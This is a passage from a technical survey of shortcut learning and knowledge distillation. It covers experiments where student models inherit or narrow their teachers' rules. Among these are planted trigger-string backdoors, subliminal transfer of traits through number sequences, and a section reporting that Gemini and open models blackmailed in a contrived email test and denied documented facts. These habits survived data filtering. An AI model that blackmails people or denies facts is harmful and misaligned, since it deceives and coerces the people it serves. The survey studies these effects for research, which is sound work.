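Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird photographs have the expected background and 50 don't, and a rule based on the bird fails on 10% of each group. The bird rule then has 100 exceptions to memorize, while a rule based on the background has only 50. Removing 900 of the photographs with the expected background leaves the bird rule with about 10 exceptions and the background rule with 50. In their experiments, a large model trained on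 less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it behaved as though it had a different goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that running to the end didn't always earn the reward, made the agent much less likely to miss the coin.

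Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of training levels that must distinguish the two goals depends on the task. Standard training produced the intended behaviour when this share was about 1% in one maze game and about 10% in two others. The agents played newly generated levels throughout training, so even a share well below 1% would have given them many exceptions to the simpler rule. A two-part code that only counted exceptions would therefore have predicted a switch to the intended behaviour at a much smaller share.

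The way SGD works may explain part of the difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network with one hidden layer. The correct label depends on whether two particular inputs differ, but a third input usually matches the label, providing a shortcut. They proved that SGD learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network is confidently right about most examples, those examples barely change the weights further, and the network makes little progress in learning the correct rule. If examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even with enough data for SGD to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

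The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the shortcut still dominated when 10% of examples contradicted it. With a larger share, the network learned the correct rule, but some of its neurons continued to follow the shortcut. What SGD learns therefore depends on the number of disagreeing examples, their share of the data, and the difficulty of the intended rule.

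### Why removing the bias would not help

A preference for simple rules is also why networks generalize at all. The unbiased learner in the seven-switch experiments did no better than chance on new settings. A learner with no bias would probably fail even on new photographs of huskies on snow, where the snow rule works. The preference for simplicity also helped in Marty and colleagues' second experiment. The alternative there required memorizing 100 patterns, so networks used the more reliable rule until they had a lot of data.

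So the difficulty with the huskies is that the network and the person find different rules simple. Paul Christiano, who also worked on iterated amplification, proposed using the person's judgement instead of the network's, and Barnes explains a simplified version of the idea. Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling dogs. The developer searches for the instructions that maximize

log P_human(z) + Σ log P_human(y | x, z)

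The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions, and the second measures how well a person following them would predict the known labels. Instructions about white pixels would score well on the second term but badly on the first. Asking people about every candidate would take too long, so the developer trains models to imitate their judgements. People then use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and the developer trains the final model on those labels, so it no longer has to extend a rule learned on snow to grass.

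Barnes describes this as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow, and people may be unable to put everything a network can learn into words. Pretraining might bring what is simple for a network closer to what is simple for a person, without written instructions. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model trained on varied data needs fewer bits to describe a complex but reliable rule, and could therefore learn it from fewer examples. For someone who knows what dogs look like, "a wolf-like dog" is a short description. It might also be short for a model trained on many pictures of dogs, but "on snow" would be short for that model too.

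## Distilled students: whose rule do they learn?

In distillation, the labels come from another network, not from rules the researchers built, as in the shortcut experiments. This teacher network can also label new inputs, so researchers can check directly how far the student agrees with it outside the training data. The cleanest check uses a student with the same architecture as its teacher. Lack of capacity then can't explain a disagreement, because a student with the teacher's weights would match it exactly.

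### Identical networks that disagree

Stanton and colleagues first tested distillation on an easy task. Their teacher was a small LeNet trained on only 200 MNIST digits, and it classified about 85% of new digits correctly. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. It then gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes too.

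Larger networks copied each other much less closely. With 56-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the distillation data. With less data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher exactly.

Adding images raised the student's agreement with its teacher on the test set but lowered it on the training images. When the researchers heavily distorted the training images, an identical student agreed with its teacher on only 60% of them. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

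Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Weights that copy the teacher therefore exist, but training from a random start didn't reach them. The student and teacher agreed on about 77% of test images whether or not they had started from the same random weights.

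Many of these students did not match their teachers even in training, so they are not stand-ins, but some are. When the researchers only cropped and flipped the training images, students matched a group of five teacher networks almost perfectly on those images but disagreed with it on about 15% of test images. In many cases, a student of a different teacher agreed with the group almost as often, so much of the agreement on test images came from the student and the group both being right.

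### A lean towards strong patterns

The disagreements follow a pattern. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the teacher's first choice on each example, in more than 20 combinations of networks and datasets. On images where the teacher was unsure, the student was often less sure than the teacher. In most of the language tasks, the student was more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was already confident. Both effects appeared in students with the same architecture as their teachers.

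Nagarajan and colleagues worked out a possible cause for linear regression. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. After training for time t, a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the pattern along a given direction, where λ measures how much the data vary along it. A student that trains for time t on the outputs of a teacher that stopped at time T has learned the product of two such shares:

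(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

Suppose λ is 1 for a strong pattern and 0.1 for a weak one, and both models train for two units of time. The student learns 75% of the strong pattern and 3% of the weak one. When the teacher had learned 75% of the strong pattern, it had already learned 13% of the weak one. The student therefore relies more on the strong pattern than the teacher did at the same stage.

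This resembles a simplicity bias, since the student neglects the finer structure in the teacher's outputs. But the theorem ranks patterns by how much the data vary along them, and a pattern along which the data vary little can still have a short description. The proof covers only linear models trained with early stopping, although Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same tendency in two kinds of small neural network.

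### What students do take from their teachers

A student can disagree with its teacher often and still have learned a lot from it. Researchers can measure how much by also training the same student on the same inputs without the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the true labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, using the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels raised accuracy from 35% to 61%. Across datasets of different sizes, accuracy improved most where distillation had brought the student closest to the teacher. Agreement never reached 100%, but it was more strongly linked to accuracy than the results of Stanton and colleagues suggested.

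In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) checked whether students also pick up their own teacher's mistakes. The networks identify which sprays of particles from a collider came from a top quark. They distilled each of six teachers into each of five students, and also trained each student without a teacher. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairings, and more than halved the distance on average.

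In every pairing, the distilled student also repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than it did when trained alone. With the strongest teacher, for example, one student repeated 235 false alarms, up from 211, and made only 100 that the teacher had avoided, down from 303. Where two teachers disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to raise a false alarm if its own teacher had done so. The smallest student, with about 1,000 weights, got no closer to its teacher than it did by training alone. All the students also learned from the true labels, so they were not pure imitators.

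Agreement is harder to interpret for language models, which write out their reasoning. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On four of six sets of mathematics problems, they found no significant correlation between a student's accuracy and how often its final answers matched the teacher's. On the other two, students that agreed more with the teacher were less accurate. The similarity between the student's and the teacher's written reasoning was also largely unrelated to accuracy. They measured this similarity mainly by overlap in wording, which is a rough guide to whether two models reason alike, though a second measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking.

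A student that learns from text may also get only one sampled answer per question, although the teacher could have given many. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found that small language models trained this way gave a narrower range of answers than their teacher. In another experiment, where all students had the same starting weights and training answers, the students' range was slightly wider than the teacher's, so the narrowing may depend on the setup. Small random changes to the starting weights made students less like the teacher and less like each other.

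Ordinary test questions can miss such differences. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites tests of distilled code models. The researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs do, and found discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that accuracy scores had not revealed. It is hard to choose inputs that reveal such differences without knowing the teacher's rule.

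### Planting a rule and following it

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, solved this problem by choosing the teacher's rule themselves. They trained language models to refuse any request containing the meaningless string "tq". Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor and study how attackers might use one. Here it is useful for measurement, because the team knows what should trigger it and can test exactly where it stops applying.

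They took 2,000 ordinary instructions, put the string into 200 of them, and paired those 200 with the fixed refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The string always came at the end of the instruction for half of the teachers, and at a random boundary between words for the other half. The teachers belonged to three families of open models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and had three or four billion weights. There were 18 teachers, three for each combination of model family and string position.

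Each teacher then answered 3,000 new instructions, 150 of which contained the string in the same kind of position. A smaller student model from the same family learned from these answers. The Qwen student had 0.5 billion weights, and the other two had one billion each. Half of the training objective rewarded the student for predicting the text of the teacher's answers, and the other half for matching the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

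For the test, the researchers wrote eight versions of each of 120 further instructions. One contained "tq", six contained other two-letter strings in the same place (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq), and one had no added string. They sampled eight answers to each version and counted how many began with the exact refusal. The selectivity of a model is

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

A is the refusal rate with "tq", and C₁ to C₆ are the refusal rates with the six control strings. A model that always refuses on "tq" and never on a control string has a selectivity of 1. A model that treats "tq" like any other stray string has a selectivity of 0, and so does a model that never refuses. The refusal rates help distinguish these two cases. The table gives averages over the three repetitions.

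| Family and position of the string | Teacher refuses: "tq" / controls (%) | Student refuses: "tq" / controls (%) | Selectivity: teacher / student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 43.7 | 0.01 / 0.51 |
| Llama, at the end | 100 / 70.6 | 96.9 / 5.8 | 0.29 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, at the end | 99.7 / 13.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 | 0.87 / 0.81 |
| Qwen, random | 96.3 / 51.4 | 16.1 / 18.6 | 0.45 / −0.03 |
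| Llama, random | 99.5 / 38.3 | 47.4 / 28.4 | 0.61 / 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 / 14.1 | 79.2 / 25.5 | 0.86 / 0.54 |

The Qwen teachers in the first row learned something very close to "refuse after any stray pair of letters" instead of the intended rule, "refuse after tq". Both rules fitted their training data equally well, because it contained "tq" and none of the control strings. Their students still refused on 95% of instructions with "tq", but on only 44% of those with a control string. In the Llama family, the refusal rate on control strings fell even further, from 71% for the teachers to 6% for the students.

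These Qwen and Llama students behaved like their teachers on both kinds of instruction in training, those ending in "tq" and those with no added string. They behaved differently from their teachers on the control strings, so they fit the description of a stand-in. The students were closer than their teachers to the rule the researchers intended.

Other students learned a broader rule than their teachers. When the string came at random positions, Gemma students refused 26% of instructions with control strings, compared with 14% for their teachers, and still refused 79% of those with "tq". Qwen students also learned a broader rule when the researchers replaced "tq" with a sentence at the end, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." They refused 96% of instructions with that sentence. They also refused 56% of those with a different sentence, compared with 45% for their teachers.

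A loss of selectivity can also mean that the student learned no rule. The Qwen students in the fourth row refused on 16% of instructions with "tq", on 19% with a control string, and on 12% with no added string. They had become a little more likely to refuse in general, so they may have failed to learn any rule rather than learned a stand-in rule.

The direction of the change also depends on the teacher's own selectivity. A student can hardly be much less selective than a teacher at 0.01, and it has little room to be more selective than one at 0.87. Still, all nine teachers trained with random positions had less selective students, and all six Qwen and Llama teachers trained with the string at the end had more selective ones. Training two more students from each Qwen and Llama teacher changed none of these directions.

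### Students without a teacher

A student might have learned to refuse from the teacher or from the 150 examples in its training data. To find out, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same 3,000 instructions without a teacher. These students were trained to give the fixed refusal to the 150 instructions that contained the string, and to give answers written by people to the rest. A third kind of student learned from the text of the teacher's answers but not its probabilities. The researchers trained this kind only for the two combinations shown in the table.

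| Selectivity of the student | No teacher | Teacher's text only | Full distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.89 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.77 | – | 0.81 |
| Qwen, random | −0.01 | – | −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 0.10 | – | 0.54 |

When the string came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students would have learned nearly the same rule without a teacher. The three Llama teachers refused on 39%, 91% and 82% of instructions with control strings, while their students all refused on between 4% and 8%. If the students had been copying their teachers' rules, their rates should have differed in the same way. Comparing only the teacher and the distilled student would have wrongly suggested that distillation had sharpened the teacher's rule.

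The teacher helped the Qwen student mostly through answers that had nothing to do with the string "tq". The student refused on about 10% of instructions ending in "tq" when it had no teacher, and on 62% when it had the teacher's text alone. Both students had the same refusals to learn from, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers.

Sumit and colleagues suggest that text written by a related model is easier for a model to predict than text written by people. The students' average training loss was between 0.6 and 1.0 on the teacher's text and about 2 on the human answers. The easier text may have left the small Qwen student more capacity for the 150 unusual examples. The researchers have not tested this, but they could do so by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style and checking whether the student then learns to refuse.

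The teacher made a clear difference in the Llama and Gemma families when the string was placed at random positions. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a string at the end always appears in the same kind of context, so 150 examples give a consistent signal. A string at random positions appears in 150 different contexts, which they suggest is harder for the student to learn without help. They present this only as an explanation that fits the results, since the experiment wasn't designed to prove it.

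When the researchers left the string "tq" out of the 3,000 instructions, no student learned the rule, and selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. Broad dispositions can sometimes pass to a student through unrelated answers, but Sumit and colleagues point out that this happens when teacher and student start from the same base model, and theirs did not.

### Where the string works

The researchers also moved the string to positions where it had not appeared in training. Qwen and Llama teachers trained with the string at the end refused only about 10% of the time when it was inside an instruction. The three Gemma teachers generalized much further, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of such instructions.

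Their distilled Gemma students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when the string was inside the instruction, about the same as Gemma students without a teacher (11% to 12%). When the string was at the end, they refused about 86% of the time in this test, which used a slightly different format from the main one. Students of the Gemma teachers trained with random positions responded to the string in both places. So the positions at which a student refused matched those in its training data, even when its teacher's rule covered more positions.

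Someone who tested these students only with the string inside the instruction might conclude that distillation had removed the rule, while testing only with the string at the end might suggest that teacher and student followed the same rule. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing the teacher and student on the same inputs, with the string at several positions, and training another student without the teacher for comparison.

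### Does simplicity explain the difference?

Sumit and colleagues say the student sets its own boundary from the data. But the data contain no control strings, so a model's response to such strings must also depend on its inductive bias, including anything it learned before this training.

In the Qwen experiments, students trained on 60 instructions ending in "tq" learned almost nothing. With 150, they refused 95% of instructions with "tq" and 44% of those with a control string. With 300, they refused 98% and 44%. Doubling the examples did not narrow the rule, because the extra "tq" examples were also consistent with the broader rule "refuse after any stray pair of letters".

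The results therefore show that teachers and students have different inductive biases, even within one family of models, but not that either bias favours simple rules, because Sumit and colleagues did not measure the complexity of any rule. Simplicity could explain both outcomes equally well, so it does not predict either one. "Refuse if the instruction ends in tq" is a short rule, which could explain why the Llama students narrowed their teachers' rule. But a language model has already learned which endings are usual, so "refuse if the ending is strange" might take even less to specify, which could explain the Qwen teachers.

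Size is another possible explanation, since every student was smaller than its teacher, but their training also differed. The teachers learned from 200 examples of the string among 2,000 instructions, at a higher learning rate and with only a small set of added weights trained. The students learned from 150 examples among 3,000, with all of their weights trained. The three families also differ in student size, the gap between teacher and student, and earlier training, so comparing them cannot isolate any of these causes.

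The experiment covers only one short string, one sentence and one refusal. It does not include near misses such as "TQ", which would show more precisely where each rule stops. Models of this type are also trained to refuse some requests, so some of the refusals on control strings may reflect a general tendency to refuse odd-looking instructions. Refusing is also a very simple behaviour, and students might copy a more complicated one differently.

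Researchers could test the role of simplicity with the method that Marty and colleagues used on coloured digits. They would train some fresh copies of a student to refuse only on "tq" and others to refuse on any stray pair of letters, with enough examples of both kinds of string to make the rule unambiguous. The simpler rule for that network is the one the copies learn from fewer examples. If students trained on "tq" alone usually learned the simpler rule in all three families, simplicity would be a good explanation for where they differ from their teachers.

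## Traits that pass from teacher to student

A refusal triggered by a meaningless string is easy to measure, but researchers can learn little from it about a model's motives, which nobody can observe directly. The nearest thing they can measure is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as getting upset when criticized or denying politically awkward facts. In several recent experiments, students picked up dispositions that their training examples never displayed. This should not happen if an imitator learns only the rule it needs for those examples.

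### Deleting the evidence

Developers turn a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant by training it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The answers often come from another model, which makes this a form of distillation. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and colleagues report that deleting the examples that show a bad habit often works surprisingly poorly for removing that habit from the resulting assistant.

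Researchers studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed negative emotion when someone repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and it doubted that the year was 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where a model reads a company's emails and learns of an executive's affair. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of another model, Olmo 3, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to them. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the answers Olmo 3 had originally learned from. Negative emotion depended much less on the teacher.

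Small groups of prompts mattered most. For blackmail, these were 540 prompts that led at least one of the models to role-play, and for date confusion, they were 734 prompts with answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed each habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

In July 2026, another researcher repeated and extended this work with open models, using 20,000 ordinary prompts from the same Olmo collection. The teacher and student came from different model families. The clearest result came from 90 test questions about documented facts on sensitive Chinese topics, such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of these facts. The student, a pretrained Llama model with three billion weights, denied about 1% before training and more than 30% afterwards. A classifier found only four prompts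 or answers among the 20,000 that touched on such topics, and the student still denied about 35% of the facts when trained without those four.

Blackmail passed from teacher to student in one case but not in another. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in almost every run. A pretrained Qwen student with nine billion weights blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after learning from it. Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger student that already had assistant training, blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (5%) before learning from the same teacher and in 116 of 450 (26%) afterward. Both students understood the scenario well enough to engage with it, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A smaller Llama student did not learn to blackmail either, but it could hardly follow the scenario.

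Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to the Qwen student even though the researcher had removed every answer in which a judge model found any trace of it. The student's outbursts were milder than the teacher's, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, but stronger than those of a student that had learned from a Llama teacher. Removing about twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63. The student stayed just as negative when the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, so the negativity did not arise simply because the student identified itself as Gemma.

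The table compares deleting the relevant examples with having another model answer them.

| Behaviour | Student before training | After learning from the teacher | Relevant examples deleted | Relevant prompts answered by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies documented facts | 1% | over 30% | 35% | 5% |
| Blackmails in the test | 5% | 26% | 26% | 9% |

The examples relevant to blackmail were 844 role-playing prompts. The original data contained almost no prompts about China, so the researcher wrote 660 new ones and had a more honest model answer them. When the Qwen teacher answered the same 660 prompts, the student denied 48% of the facts.

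The shortcut experiments suggest why replacing answers works better than deleting them. Deleting the examples leaves nothing in the data that contradicts the teacher's habit. New answers supply exceptions to it, and in both cases only 3% to 4% of the examples had to change.

It is still uncertain how the remaining answers carried the habits. The judges may have missed very mild versions, or general political content may have shaped the answers about China. Google DeepMind also considers whether a student infers what kind of assistant would write such answers and then adopts the rest of that assistant's character. When the researchers mixed the two teachers' answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which fits this idea. But the three habits responded differently to the same changes, so the student probably did not learn a single Gemini-like trait. *Imprinting* (2026)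 examines a similar transfer between model families, using only correct answers to ordinary tasks. Its teachers differ in how they weigh safety against pragmatism.

### Broad properties and rare triggers

Some properties of a teacher pass to students much more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds. They trained some teachers on questions from either the very difficult GPQA science test or the school-level ARC-Challenge, and others to refuse any request containing a trigger. The triggers were the word "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

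Each student then learned from its teacher's output on 3,000 unrelated prompts, which asked for number sequences or answers to general questions. Some students trained only on the teacher's text, while others learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely next tokens. No student's training data included a triggered refusal. The table gives averages over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the last row also averages over the four triggers.

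| Average in % | Before distillation | Text: numbers / answers | Probabilities: numbers / answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on GPQA | 26.3 | 29.4 / 31.1 | 28.2 / 31.1 |
| Correct on ARC-Challenge | 72.7 | 75.1 / 75.9 | 74.7 / 75.2 |
| Refuses when the trigger is present | 2.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 9.9 / 31.0 |

The teachers refused on more than 99% of prompts with a trigger, but the students that learned from text refused no more often than before. Students that learned by matching the teacher's probabilities picked up much more of the rule. With the three-word trigger, one student's refusal rate reached 85.5%.

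The gains on GPQA are less convincing. The test version has 198 questions, so three percentage points is about six questions, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once. Number sequences raised the smallest Qwen student's score by 3.5 points when the teacher had trained on GPQA and by 2.0 points when it had not. The same student's result on ARC-Challenge is stronger. The student's score fell from 50.0% to 47.4% with the ordinary teacher's numbers and rose to 56.3% with numbers from the teacher trained on ARC-Challenge. The Gemma students barely improved on that test, though one already scored 89%.

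Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to where each property affects the teacher's output. A broad property slightly changes the teacher's predictions at many points in a text, so even unrelated text contains traces of it. A triggered refusal changes almost nothing when the trigger is absent. The teacher's full probabilities can still show small changes that are lost when a single word is sampled, especially if the trigger includes common words. In the planted-refusal experiments, too, no student learned the refusal rule from data that lacked the trigger string.

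### Is a broad trait the shorter rule?

Students may favour broad traits because broad traits are simpler to describe, though none of these experiments tested this explanation. For example, "Deny awkward facts" is a simpler rule than "Deny awkward facts if the question contains BadMagic, and otherwise answer honestly", which also has to specify the trigger and the behaviour without it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support by examining what happens inside the student. The researchers gave a model an instruction such as "You love cats", had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on those sequences. The instruction's effect on the teacher was close to adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal signals. Training on the teacher's sequences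 produced a similar vector in the student. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the preference barely transferred. A fixed vector pushes the model in the same direction whatever the input, so it is plausibly a short rule.

Instructions that a steering vector could not approximate did not transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on a Qwen model (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), neither adding the vector nor training on the teacher's numbers made the model prefer them. "You love frogs" has as many words as "You love cats", so if length matters here, it must be measured in terms of what the model already represents.

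Another possible explanation is the amount of evidence for each rule, rather than its length. Suppose a broad trait slightly changes the teacher's choice of words, so that each word provides 0.001 bits of evidence for it. Over 3,000 answers of 100 words each, this adds up to 300 bits, which would justify learning a rule that takes 200 extra bits to describe. A rule about a trigger that never appears in the data, and leaves no other trace there, has no evidence to justify even one extra bit. The student would therefore learn the broad trait instead, even if it were the longer rule. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) fits this account, since it argues that hidden traits become more visible in students as the amount of data grows.

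Students also do not always reduce a teacher's trait to its broadest form. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers harmful in one narrow setting, such as tutoring on medical subjects. They then trained students, which started from the same model as the teachers, on harmless prompts. The students' harmful behaviour spread to other subjects, but it was strongest on the task the teacher had learned to do badly.

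To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, Askin and colleagues trained students to match one teacher's probabilities on answers written by another model. Students of a teacher made harmful in medical tutoring gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time when trained on that teacher's own text, and 51.7% when trained on text by a model made harmful in summarizing sports. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the medical model's. The pattern of harmful answers across tasks also followed the teacher that supplied the probabilities. These differences would not have remained if the students had learned only to be harmful in general.

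### Learning to like owls from numbers

A student's starting point can explain transfers that are hard to explain by simplicity. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that appeared to refer to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls. This subliminal learning worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. The shortest rule for continuing the numbers should not involve owls, so a bias toward short rules doesn't readily explain why the student learned the preference.

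Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from. Training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance ε in a direction Δ, so its new weights are θ₀ + εΔ. Let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs on some unrelated input change with each weight. On that input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one small step of size α to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

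δ = αε JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δ · Δ = αε ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the overlap between their steps is positive, a small enough step by the student also reduces the loss the teacher was trained on, even though the student never saw that task. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same condition geometrically, as a step that brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

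A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights at zero. Training the teacher to give a higher output for the input (1, 1) moves its weights to (0.1, 0.1), which raises that output to 0.2. The student is trained only on the input (1, 0), for which the teacher's output is 0.1. Matching that output raises the student's first weight to 0.1. This also raises its output for (1, 1) to 0.1, half of the teacher's increase, even though the teacher never trained on (1, 0).

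Training a student to match the teacher on one input can make it match less closely on another. Suppose a student starts from the weights 3 and −5, so its output for (1, 1) is −2. To match the teacher on (1, 0), training lowers the student's first weight from 3 to 0.1. Its output for (1, 1) then falls to −4.9, which is further from the teacher's 0.2 than −2 was.

### How much the theorem explains

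A critic objected in an online discussion that the theorem gives only a weak lower bound. The overlap may be zero, and without the experiments one might have expected numbers and owls to be almost unrelated. In the two-weight model, for example, a student that sees only the input (1, −1) learns nothing, because the teacher's two changes cancel. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait.

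A co-author of the theorem agreed that it would not have predicted the experimental results, but replied that ruling out half of the possible directions is still informative. Two language models asked about the setup had both answered that the student could move away from the teacher on other inputs. The co-author also listed the theorem's three assumptions, all of which the owl experiment breaks: the teacher and student each take a single small step, the student sees the teacher's full outputs instead of sampled text, and nobody filters the data.

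Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the overlap persists over many steps. Their networks had one output for each of the ten MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

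The student's steps were almost unrelated to learning digits. On average, the direction that improved the match with the teacher and the direction that improved digit recognition were about 89.6 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Yet the overlap was positive in 78% of steps, and removing the positive part cut accuracy to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The critic was right that the overlap can be tiny, but repeated over many steps, it was enough to pass on much of the skill.

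Unlike this small network, language models have two starting points, the random weights before pretraining and the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student shared. They used versions of Pythia, an open model with 160 million weights, and measured how much more likely students became to name the teacher's favourite animal. The last column counts only students whose preference was stronger than that of every control student.

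| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 97% | 35.3 |
| The same random weights, but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The same order of data, but different random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but most of the effect in this experiment depended on it. Sharing the same random weights was not enough, because pretraining on the same data in a different order removed most of the gain. In a second family of models, sharing the pretrained weights again gave the largest gains, but sharing only the random weights did not help. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, sharing the teacher's pretrained weights did not consistently help. This is one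 reason the habits in the July experiments could pass between model families.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Blank and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) with an adaptive optimizer. Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small model by training all the weights with plain SGD. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. A preference that depends so much on the surrounding text is weaker than the word "disposition" usually suggests.

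### A student that starts from nothing

A student trained from random weights to imitate a teacher can fail to pick up skills that the teacher has learned to hide. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous skill by training the model to perform badly at it. The skill usually returns after a little further training, which suggests that the model had only suppressed it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfectly imitating a model that never had the skill would keep the skill from returning.

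The researchers pretrained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. Then they trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched their teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained both students on Korean text, the one that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the English-only teacher. The result was the same when the hidden skill was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction.

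The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so both would have scored very high on a test of fidelity. They differed in what a little more training could bring out, and since they had the same teacher, that difference came from their starting weights. The prior over functions, P(f), can't distinguish them either, because it depends only on outputs.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a method for removing skills. They first suppress the skill in a model, then distil that model into a fresh student. To save computing power, they also tried students that start from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

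θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

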